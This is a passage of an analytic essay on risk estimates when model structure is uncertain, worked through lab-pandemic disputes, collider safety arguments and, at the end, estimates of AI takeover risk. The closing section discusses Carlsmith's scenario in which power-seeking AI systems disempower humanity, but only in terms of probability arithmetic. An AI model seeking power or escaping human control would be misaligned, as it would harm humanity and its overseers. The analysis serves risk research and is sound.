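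Yao and colleagues recommend an alternative called stacking, which weights the models so that their combination best predicts observations left out of the fitting. This suits cases where every model is imperfect, because the method optimizes the combination instead of trying to identify a single best model. Stacking requires observed outcomes, so a modeller could use it to combine models of minor laboratory accidents, which happen often enough to count, but not models of laboratory-caused pandemics.

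Their first preference is to build a larger model that contains the competing models as special cases, such as a laboratory model whose theft rate can be zero or higher. The modeller then needs a distribution for that rate instead of a weight for each model.

### Adding a term for the model's error

Instead of listing alternative models, an analyst can add a term for the difference between the model and reality. The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed this in 2001 for fitting computer models to observations. In simplified form:

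observation = model output + discrepancy + measurement error

The discrepancy between a model and the real system has its own probability distribution, which can vary with the conditions. With many observations, the analyst can estimate its typical size from the gap that remains after fitting the model. But a wrong parameter and a wrong equation can produce the same gap, so the analyst may not be able to tell from the data how much of the error comes from each. A discrepancy estimated under ordinary conditions may also be a poor guide to the discrepancy under extreme ones.

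For the laboratories, there are no observed pandemics from which to estimate the discrepancy, but the analyst can calculate how large it would have to be for the mean to reach the limit of 0.002. Suppose the model's result is too high or too low by an uncertain factor, equally likely in either direction, and the logarithm of that factor follows a normal distribution. The mean then reaches the limit when the 90% interval for the factor runs from about 1/2.7 to 2.7. Someone who thinks the model could easily be wrong by a factor of three should therefore expect the mean to exceed the limit.

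This test covers errors that nobody has identified, which reruns and logic trees cannot. But it assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, which can understate the risk because a missing pathway can only add to it. If omissions make the true frequency 20% higher than the model's estimate on average, the mean reaches the limit without any other discrepancy. The analyst also has to choose the size of the term with almost no evidence, and cannot tell from a single term which part of the model to improve.

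### Can a structure have a probability?

Logic trees and Bayesian averaging both treat a model's weight as a probability. Critics object that it makes no sense to assign a probability to a model known to be false. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) calls this the main objection to averaging when the true model is not on the list. It still defends the practice, arguing that averaging a rich set of wrong models can approximate the truth better than any one of them.

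*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) avoids the objection by redefining a model's weight as the probability that it is the most useful model in its family. A weight near one then means only that the model seems more useful than the others, even if none is very useful. *Bayesian model averaging in model-based clustering and density estimation* (2015) likewise conditions every model's probability on the set of models considered.

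Redefining the weights as the chance that each of the four models is the most useful makes them coherent, but a regulator needs to know the chance that pandemics will happen more than 0.002 times a year. A model could be very likely to be the most useful of the four and still put the frequency on the wrong side of that limit.

The objection is much weaker for some structural assumptions than for others. Thieves either can or cannot get into the laboratories, so an expert can assign a probability to this as to any other unknown fact. A straight-line equation for escapes is an approximation that nobody believes is exactly right. The weight an analyst gives it can only express how much the analyst wants to rely on it, so the analyst should not present the weighted result as an ordinary probability.

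Analysts who reject weights can report the range of results across all the credible structures. For the four models in the table, the range is 0.00167 to 0.00291, which includes the limit of 0.002. The regulator learns that the verdict depends on the structure, and which assumptions matter. If all four results had been below the limit, the regulator could have accepted the verdict without agreement on weights.

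This works less well when the range spans the limit, because the regulator still has to decide. A single implausible model can also make the range arbitrarily wide. Officials may then count the models and conclude that the work is too dangerous because three of the four put the risk above the limit. But counting weights the models equally, and nobody has defended those weights either. An analyst can avoid choosing a weight by reporting the break-even weight. The regulator then has to judge only whether theft deserves a weight above 0.42, and people who disagree about the exact weight may still agree on that.

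### Ensembles and shared errors

Jackson and colleagues argue that AI risk needs several models instead of one, partly because different decisions need different models. A model for judging whether a system has crossed a risk threshold should be clearest near the threshold, while a model for choosing safeguards should accurately represent how each safeguard prevents harm.

Their other reason is uncertainty about structure. They suggest maintaining an ensemble, a set of models with slightly different assumptions, and comparing or averaging the results. If the results agree, confidence in the estimate increases. If they differ, the analyst can look for the assumption responsible. Models that give different estimates of the damage may still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. That is enough for choosing a safeguard, but to conclude that a risk is above or below a limit, the analyst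 needs models that all put it on the same side.

In weather forecasting, Bayesian averaging has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower prediction intervals than the raw ensemble. Catastrophe modeling is only partly comparable, because weather forecasters soon find out what happened and can correct the weights, while catastrophe modelers may never see an outcome.

Models can agree because they share an error. Suppose five teams each have a 10% chance of omitting an important pathway. If they make the mistake independently, the chance that all five omit it is one in 100,000. If they all take their pathways from the same published list, the chance could be as high as 10%. Agreement between the five models would not show which of these cases applied.

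Jackson and colleagues partly recognise the problem. Modellers can cover only a small share of possible scenarios, so their results may be lower bounds on the total risk, and averaging several lower bounds does not estimate the total. An ensemble is therefore most informative when its models give different results, or when different teams have built them from different data and lists of scenarios. A set of models made by adjusting one original can still show which of the adjusted assumptions matter, but similar results across the set are weak evidence that the original was right.

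### The chance that the argument is flawed

All the methods so far assume that the analyst has done the calculation properly and has chosen suitable theories. Ord and colleagues consider the chance that some part of the argument for a low risk is wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe would have a one in 1,000 chance if it were. The probability that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs is then one in a million, so the total probability of catastrophe is about 1,000 times the report's figure.

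Ord and colleagues argue that flaws are common enough to matter, citing a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. This estimate is a rough guide to other fields. The rate of serious error could be lower, because not every retracted paper has a wrong conclusion, or higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

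"Probing the Improbable" finds the usual division between model and parameter uncertainty too crude for assessing low-probability, high-stakes risks, and divides a risk argument into theory, model and calculation. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed because the physics of his time was incomplete, while the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had a sound theory but an inadequate model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. An analyst could test every structural assumption and parameter in a model and still miss a mistake of that kind, because it would affect every run.

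The formula has much less effect when the calculated risk is already substantial. In the laboratory example, with a 10% chance that the model is flawed, the overall mean reaches 0.002 only if the average frequency given a flaw is about 0.005, three times the model's own figure. That is possible, but the model's estimate would still account for three-quarters of the total. When the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost all the risk can come from the possibility of a flaw.

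### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared it could produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. One influential analysis used this evidence to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

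Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The calculated risk would then make up most of the total risk only if the chance of disaster given an error was below about one in 1.5 million.

In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the wider safety case. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. They corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

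*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that, in the later dispute over black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument behind that figure has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in ten billion, the total probability of disaster is about 10⁻¹⁴, which is 10²⁶ times the calculated figure. Lowering the calculated figure to 10⁻⁵⁰ would make no practical difference to the total.

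### When P(X | not A) is unknown

The obvious objection, which Ord and colleagues concede, is that we have very little idea how likely a catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. Any total that depends on this probability seems to be a guess, and someone who wanted to stop a project could choose a high value for it.

We can calculate a break-even value for the probability of disaster if a safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below about 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument.

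Physicists could probably estimate P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Finding a flaw in one argument does not remove all other evidence of safety, and many flaws leave the conclusion intact. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected upper bound on the risk was lower than the earlier one. That is only one case, and it also shows that experts can overlook a flaw for years. But it suggests that P(X | not A) can be far below the even odds that complete ignorance might seem to imply.

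Ord and colleagues rely on a similar judgement when answering the complaint that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. They say that a falling pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. This is a sensible answer, but using the formula then requires a prior judgement about which disasters have a plausible mechanism, so people who disagreed about black holes before seeing the formula may still disagree afterwards.

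Given this objection, the formula cannot produce a reliable total, but it does show why a reader should not treat the safety report's figure as the total. Doing so assumes that the unknown term is zero, which has less support than most other values.

A second argument can reduce the unknown term if it does not depend on the first. The 2008 safety analysis of black holes at CERN has three parts. The first is that any black holes would quickly decay. The second is that, if they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays. The third is that, even if that were wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each part independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. The chance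 is higher if the parts share a mistaken assumption about gravity, so a reviewer should look first for premises that appear in more than one part.

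## Matching evidence to inputs: the dispute over laboratory-caused pandemics

Whether two safety arguments share a mistaken premise, or two safeguards share a weakness, is a question of fact that accident counts will rarely answer. An analyst therefore has to match the evidence to the input, or risk spending years narrowing the uncertainty in a number that could not have changed the conclusion.

### What each kind of evidence can change

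Event counts, trials and direct measurements narrow the range of plausible values for a parameter. In the laboratory example, a log of escapes narrows the range for the escape rate, but slowly, because escapes are rare. If the log records four escapes, the 95% confidence interval for the true average over the same period is 1.1 to 10.2, a ninefold range. With forty escapes, the range would be less than twofold.

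Testing structural assumptions requires evidence about how events happen. If a worker mistakenly carries a live sample out of a laboratory and nobody falls ill, the count of infections stays at zero, but the analyst now knows of a pathway that begins outside the laboratory. If inspectors find that alarms and air filters tend to break down in the same weeks, the analyst can no longer treat the failures as independent and multiply their probabilities. Investigators can also reconstruct an accident to learn which safeguards the virus got past, and in what order.

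Researchers can also use an experiment to distinguish between two mechanisms if the mechanisms predict different results. For example, they need measurements at low doses to tell a straight-line dose-response curve from one with a threshold.

### Asking experts for a number

When analysts have no data from the site in question, NCRP's *A Guide for Uncertainty Analysis in Dose and Risk Assessments*, from the US council on radiation protection, recommends formal elicitation of expert judgement. Murray and colleagues use a version called the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It usually runs as follows:

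1. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.
2. The experts see one another's answers without names attached and discuss the reasons for the differences.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. The analyst combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

The private first round keeps a senior expert from setting the number for everyone else. The discussion often reveals that two people understood the question differently. The experts don't have to agree at the end, so the spread in their final estimates shows how much they still disagree.

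The regulator's decision can depend on how the analyst averages the experts' estimates. Suppose three experts put the chance that an escape starts a pandemic at 2%, 5% and 30%. The ordinary average is 12%, above the break-even value of 10%, so the regulator would forbid the work. The geometric average, which suits quantities that people know only to within some factor, is 6.7%, and the median is 5%. The regulator would permit the work under either of these. The analyst should therefore choose the type of average before seeing the answers, or report all three results.

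Elicitation also has more basic limits. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the obstacles to modelling AI risk. An expert is well calibrated if about 90% of their 90% intervals contain the true value. Analysts can test this with questions whose answers are known, but an expert who does well on minor accidents may do badly on pandemics, and no one will soon discover the error. A panel asked only for the chance that an escape starts a pandemic will also never mention theft, however carefully the analyst follows the four steps, so it makes sense to ask first what the model has left out.

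### Scoring where a number came from

An elicited guess and a rate from a thousand trials look the same in a spreadsheet. To distinguish them, the philosophers Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz devised a notation in 1990 called NUSAP, for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are the value, what it measures and its range. Assessment is an overall judgement of reliability, and pedigree describes how the number was produced.

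Analysts commonly score pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria, such as how directly the data measures the quantity, how much of it there is, how sound the method was, and whether anyone has checked the result independently. A crude guess would score 0 on most of these, and a large set of direct measurements would score 4.

A low score means that the number has weak support. It does not show whether the number is too high or too low, or whether the number matters, and it cannot be converted into a width for the interval. The scores are more useful alongside the break-even values, because an input with a poor pedigree and a nearby break-even value is the one to study first.

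### Two estimates from the same records

By early 2012, two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a stand-in for people. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025) reports that the studies' leading authors and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, and that the pause lasted a year. Researchers were already publishing estimates of the risk when the US government paused new funding for such experiments in October 2014.

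In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does such research. They multiplied the rate at which laboratory workers become infected by the chance that an infection spreads worldwide. They took the infection rate from US reports from 2004 to 2010 on laboratories handling the most tightly regulated pathogens. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. They took the chance of worldwide spread, 5% to 60%, from published simulations and simple models.

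They also gave a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The lower figure looks like a slip, since their own inputs (24% of 7 billion people infected, of whom 1% die) give about 17 million.

Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, applied the same 0.2% to the whole field. With ten laboratories working for ten years, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%. Their worst case used 2.4% per laboratory-year, which makes at least one escape 91% likely. They multiplied this by a 30% chance that an escape leads to a pandemic and got 27%. But at that rate there would be 2.4 escapes on average, and their calculation treats them as a single escape. If each escape separately has a 30% chance of starting a pandemic, the figure is about 51%. The worst-case probability is therefore higher than they reported, although it depends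 on a rate from an early assessment of a single planned facility for animal diseases.

Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two ferret studies, started with the same US reports but reached a very different answer. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he estimated that his laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam would cause an infection that spreads to others less than once in 33 billion years.

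The two calculations can be compared step by step. Both start from a 5% to 60% chance of spread, so this range cancels out.

| Step in Fouchier's calculation | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|
| Counts fewer than one viral infection, not four infections of any kind | 4 |
| Uses a rate per person, for ten people, not a rate per laboratory | 3.4 |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 |
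| Vaccination of workers | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine of exposed workers | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 |
| All steps together | about 40 million |

In the table, the first five steps lower the infection rate by a factor of about 2,000, and the last three lower the chance of spread by a factor of 20,000, so the chance of spread accounts for more of the disagreement between Klotz and Fouchier. Klotz, however, said in remarks included in NIH's *Combined Public Comments* (2015) that he and Fouchier agreed that the probability of escape was "the key challenge in this debate".

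### What the count can settle

The dispute begins with a parameter, the rate of laboratory infections. Fouchier noted that none of the reported infections involved a virus, and concluded that the rate for viruses must be below 1 in 2,044 laboratory-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015) corrects the statistics. After zero events, the 95% interval for the rate runs from zero to about three divided by the number of laboratory-years. Here the upper end is 3 ÷ 2,044, or 0.15%, which is three-quarters of Lipsitch and Inglesby's own estimate of 0.2%. The absence of viral infections is therefore only weak evidence that the true rate is below their estimate.

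The correct upper end is higher. The 2,044 laboratory-years include bacteriology laboratories and containment levels above and below 3, because nobody had published separate figures. If a quarter of them were in virus laboratories at level 3, the upper end would be 0.6%. For the same reason, Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.2% is probably too low as a rate for level 3. A table of laboratory-years by type of work would correct both numbers without data from new accidents.

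Fouchier also pointed to a decade of influenza transmission studies without a recorded infection. If six laboratories had done such work throughout, they would have accumulated 60 laboratory-years. The upper end of the interval would then be 5% a year, which is 25 times the rate he was disputing.

The choice of what to count affects the estimated infection rate more than statistical uncertainty does. Fouchier's second step uses the 70,000 person-years in the US reports, which count everyone with permission to enter, so four infections give a rate of about 0.006% per person-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby also cite the laboratories of a US research institute, which recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work at level 3, or about 1% per full-time year. That rate is more than 160 times as high, and the 95% intervals for the two rates are far from overlapping, so chance cannot explain the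 difference.

Some of the difference may reflect better practice, because the institute's records cover 1982 to 2003. But Lipsitch and Inglesby note that people with permission to enter a laboratory may spend little time in it. A rate per hour of exposure is therefore better. The choice of unit is a structural assumption about what the risk grows with.

The number of laboratories was easier to check. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, assumed 30. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, put it at just over a handful. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) gives 14 for 2017, so each was off by a factor of about two, which hardly matters given the gap of 40 million between their estimates.

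In Klotz's calculation, expected deaths depend much more on the chance of spread than on the infection rate. Klotz accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument but kept the chance of a pandemic at 10%, and still got 4,200 expected deaths over ten years from 30 laboratories. With Fouchier's highest figure for spread, the same calculation gives about one death.

### Whether ordinary laboratories are a fair comparison

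Fouchier's strongest argument is that his staff work through gloves fitted to airtight boxes, while workers in a typical level 3 laboratory handle viruses in open-fronted cabinets. Lipsitch and Inglesby agree that an assessment should take some account of this difference, but they call his factor of 10 arbitrary. Fouchier later agreed that it was an assumption that needed more analysis.

The factor of 10 would score close to zero on a pedigree scale. The 65% vaccine effectiveness that Fouchier assumes would score much higher, since it comes from studies of healthy adults. He thinks that figure is too low for his own staff, who have high antibody levels. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that some of the experiments involve viruses that have no licensed vaccine, a point Fouchier also conceded.

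They also identify an error that better vaccine trials could not fix. Workers in the US laboratories already received vaccines and prompt treatment for many of the pathogens they handled. The 0.2% is therefore partly a rate for protected workers, and reducing it again for vaccines and drugs counts the same protection twice. An analyst could determine how far this applies by checking what protection each infected worker had.

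Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the research was justified by the claim that ferrets help predict what will happen in people. If ferrets are a poor guide, the experiments are less dangerous but also less useful for spotting the next pandemic, so an analyst who lowers the risk estimate for this reason must also lower the estimated benefit.

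### Safeguards that one mistake can bypass

The five safeguards in the table together divide the risk by about 1.4 million. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add, they account for about 81% of the gap. The infection count accounts for 8%, the choice of unit for 7% and the ferret step for 4%.

Some of the dispute is about parameters, such as how effective each safeguard is. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate from clinical data that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. But multiplying the safeguards' factors together is a structural choice, which assumes that each safeguard works equally well whether or not the others have failed.

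In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported three incidents in which staff moved dangerous material out of level 3 containment. In two, staff believed the material was no longer infectious, and in the third they did not know that a sample contained a deadly strain of bird flu. A mistake like this bypasses sealed cabinets, trained staff and quarantine rules all at once, because the people who receive the material don't know they need them.

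Fouchier objected that the incidents caused no infections, so he could not see how they would affect his calculation. He is right that they add nothing to the count of infections, but they reveal a route that his multiplication leaves out, which makes them evidence about the model's structure. Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, observes that the two sides disagreed about what counts as evidence as well as about method. Much of that disagreement goes away if modelers use near misses to identify pathways and infections to estimate rates.

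If one in 1,000 of the pandemics that an ordinary laboratory would cause starts in a way that bypasses every safeguard, the safeguards can reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000 at most, however good each one is. The gap between the two estimates then shrinks from 40 million to about 27,000. If the share is one in ten, the gap is about 270.

The three incidents are not enough to estimate that share, because nobody knows how many transfers went safely or how many such mistakes would lead to an infection. But a regulator can reach a verdict without knowing the share precisely. Suppose the ten laboratories in the laboratory example did this work, with a limit of 0.002 pandemics a year. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, they would cause between 0.001 and 0.012 a year. Even at the top of that range, the safeguards need to reduce the risk only sixfold, so the break-even share is about 17% whether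 the safeguards would otherwise divide the risk by a thousand or a million.

In *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) simulated an escape in the Netherlands and found a 5% to 15% chance that nobody would detect it, depending on how contagious the virus was and how often it caused symptoms. An undetected infection bypasses both quarantine and prompt treatment, but not vaccination. If that were the only way past the safeguards, the ten laboratories would stay just within the limit. Material removed by mistake or a higher infection rate could take them over it. Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years are consistent with a rate of 0.5%, at which the break-even share falls to about 7%. Infection records are then useful after all, but mainly when combined with evidence on how often safeguards are bypassed.

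A similar disagreement arose over a US animal-disease laboratory planned for Kansas. The first official assessment put the chance of an infection from a release of foot-and-mouth virus at about 70% over 50 years, and a revised one put it at 0.11%. Klotz and Sylvester quote a committee of the US National Research Council, which blamed the revised figure on optimistic estimates of human error and "inappropriate treatment of dependencies".

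### The Gryphon study

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific during the funding pause to assess the research. The principal investigator's January 2016 presentation, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), describes an eight-month study that assessed accidents quantitatively, deliberate misuse partly quantitatively, and benefits. Gryphon reported how the risk of research on modified influenza viruses and coronaviruses differed from the risk of research on the natural ones.

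This design avoids much of the earlier dispute. Suppose a modification raises the chance that an infection starts a pandemic from 5% to 10%. The risk doubles whether workers become infected once in 500 laboratory-years or once in a million, because the infection rate is the same for both viruses and cancels out. Only inputs that differ between the two viruses can affect the comparison, such as how easily they spread, how often they kill, and whether vaccines and drugs work against them. The cancellation is a structural assumption. It fails if laboratories handle the modified virus under stricter containment, or if the modified virus infects workers more easily.

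Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that Gryphon had to use a relative measure of risk because too much of the biosafety data needed for an absolute one was missing, although researchers could in principle collect it. A relative result cannot by itself show whether a risk exceeds a threshold. Doubling the natural virus's risk may be harmless if that risk is a thousand times below the threshold, but not if it is just below.

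Other researchers have nevertheless taken absolute figures from the study. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites it for a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident with this research in the United States causes a pandemic. It then doubles the figure to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four, assuming that only a quarter of the research is in the United States, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%. The first adjustment adds a pathway and the second widens the scope, so the eightfold increase comes entirely from structural assumptions. Given what Gryphon's own staff wrote about the missing data, the range deserves less confidence than the comparison between viruses.

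In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) examined only the chapter on accidents because he had less than a month to respond to about a thousand pages.

### Changes in policy and reporting

The US government lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and introduced a framework for reviewing individual projects. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (2024), the framework covers work that enhances a pathogen "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread in human populations" and likely to cause serious illness or death. These criteria concern the pathogen's properties, so officials can apply them without settling how often laboratory workers become infected. In May 2025 a presidential order suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until a new policy was in place, but it did not settle the infection rate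 either.

Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote in 2015 that laboratory infections were generally under-reported internationally, partly because many high-containment laboratories did not routinely test their workers' blood for signs of past infection. The 2026 study of routine screening lists more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens worldwide between 1975 and 2016. These include three outbreaks of SARS linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, which show that viruses can infect laboratory workers even though the US reports included no viral infections. But a list of known exposures has no denominator for calculating a rate, and it omits exposures that nobody noticed.

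The study models what would happen if laboratories tested their workers regularly instead of waiting for them to report an accident or fall ill. Such tests could also supply two of the missing inputs. The number of infections per hour worked would narrow the estimate of the infection rate, and the share of infections that only the test revealed would replace the simulated 5% to 15%. That share can be estimated only if some infections occur, and a few years of testing might find none, so laboratories would have to pool their results across many sites and include less dangerous pathogens, which infect workers more often.

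## Models of AI takeover and forecasts of AI progress

Unlike laboratory infections, AI takeover has no records to pool, so estimates of its risk rest almost entirely on judgement. The estimate that other analysts have most often reworked splits this judgement into six steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the chance that AI systems whose objectives conflict with ours will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The estimate concerns systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans using an accurate picture of how power works. Carlsmith gave each premise in his argument a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

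| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total falls to 3% at | Total rises to 10% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 38% | Never |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 47% | Never |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 23% | 78% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 38% | Never |
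| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 23% | 78% |
| The loss of control destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 55% | Never |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5% and called "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%. Each probability is conditional on the premises before it, so multiplying them is valid even if the premises are related.

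The last two columns give each premise's break-even values, the probabilities at which the total would equal each of two illustrative limits if the other five probabilities were unchanged. Only two premises could raise the total to 10% on their own. Even if powerful AI were certain to arrive by 2070, the total would rise only to 7.9%, so shorter timelines cannot fully explain Carlsmith's revision. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise, but he does not say which in his note.

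### Where the 1.6% came from

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15% if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). It said a figure such as 3% would greatly change its strategy, which made 3% a rough threshold.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Froolow 2022) gives an estimate of 1.6%. Froolow, whose background is in health economics, searched online forums for models that assigned a probability to each step and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that used the same structure. He then surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps similar to Carlsmith's. The survey assumed that AGI exists and added a step to exclude disasters that someone causes with AI on purpose. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%.

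To include the disagreement among respondents, Froolow ran a simulation 5,000 times. Each run picked a respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, then multiplied the six answers. Froolow summarised the results with the geometric mean of their odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. This mean is the 5,000th root of the product of the odds, converted back into a probability.

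The essay also gave the simple mean of the runs. Replying to comments, Froolow later calculated both averages for the respondents' own totals, each based on one person's six answers.

| | Simple mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own six answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers from different respondents mixed at random | 9.65% | 1.6% |

The choice of average therefore matters far more than the simulation. When the steps are independent, as they are in the simulation, the expected risk is just the product of the means:

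E[p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆] = E[p₁] × E[p₂] × … × E[p₆]

The expected risk can be calculated without the simulation. Froolow multiplied the simple means of the survey answers and got 9.74%, attributing the small difference from 9.65% to missing answers. Uncertainty about the steps does not lower the expected risk as long as their means stay the same.

The earlier 18.7% was higher because Froolow had used the geometric mean of the odds for each step as well as for the final results. If two people answer 10% and 99%, the simple mean is 54.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 77%. This average exaggerated the risk at the individual steps, then reduced it when applied to the final results.

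### What a geometric mean can tell a funder

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 50% chance that it is 20%. The geometric mean of the odds gives a risk of 1.6%, the same as Froolow's headline figure. But about 100 out of 1,000 worlds with these chances would suffer a catastrophe, so the relevant risk for a funder deciding how much to spend on prevention is 10%.

Froolow's own results show that 1.6% is too low as an overall probability. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the runs, so the overall probability is at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, even if the risk in every other run is zero.

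The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. The average estimate can be millions of civilisations per galaxy even if there is a good chance of none, because a few very high possibilities can pull up the average. The paper estimates the chance that the number is zero, which depends on the whole distribution. Froolow's model estimates the probability of a single event, and when that probability is uncertain, the overall chance of the event is the mean of the distribution.

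Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean for combining several people's estimates of the same event, and Froolow defended it on those grounds. The median instead gives the level that the risk is as likely to be above as below. In this simulation it was just under 3%, since about 51% of the runs put the risk below 3%. Froolow's more careful claim, that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, therefore follows from the simulation. It is compatible with a 9.65% chance of catastrophe because about 5% of the runs put the risk at 50% or more.

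Froolow argued that this spread was the real finding and that funders should pay to learn whether the risk is low or high, since the two cases call for different strategies. That is a sound argument for research. Judging by the answers, one of the most useful things to study is the chance that a power-seeking AI could go on to disempower humanity.

A few extreme answers also strongly affected the headline estimate. Dropping the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each step, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%, above the 3% limit.

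### Mixing optimists with pessimists

The simulation also assumes that a respondent's answers to different steps are independent. Suppose an optimist gives each of the six steps a probability of 20% and a pessimist gives each 90%. Their overall risk estimates are 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. If a simulation instead draws each step's answer at random from the two respondents, the mean probability at each step is 55%, and the expected risk is 0.55⁶, or 2.8%. The result is lower by nearly a factor of ten because most runs combine answers from both respondents.

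In the survey the effect was smaller, a fall from 17.3% to 9.65%. Froolow had warned that the method was very sensitive to correlations, but thought those in the survey were too weak to change the main conclusion. That holds for the simple mean if the limit is 3%, since both figures exceed it, but with a limit of 15%, assuming independence would reverse the verdict.

Keeping each person's answers together is the better default, because people who expect AI to be easy to control often have a reason that affects several steps. It can be wrong for someone who understands the technology well but is badly informed about politics.

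### Routes that a chain leaves out

Critics also objected to the model's chain structure, in which catastrophe happens only if every step goes wrong, so each added step can only lower the total probability. But an AI catastrophe might not need all six steps. People might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, and even if safe systems are easy to build, somebody may still build an unsafe one.

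In 2022, the researcher Nate Soares reversed the argument by treating catastrophe as the default and listing what has to go right to avoid it. This choice of structure can affect the result more than the probabilities assigned to each step. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a 60% chance, its probability is 4.7%. That probability rises to 95% if survival instead requires six things to go right, each with the same 60% chance.

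One critic added that people tend to avoid extreme probabilities, which biases the combined estimate downward when a chain has many steps. Someone who considers all six steps nearly certain but answers 80% for each ends up with an overall probability of 26%. The critic expected a survey based on Soares's structure to give a far higher but equally unreliable figure.

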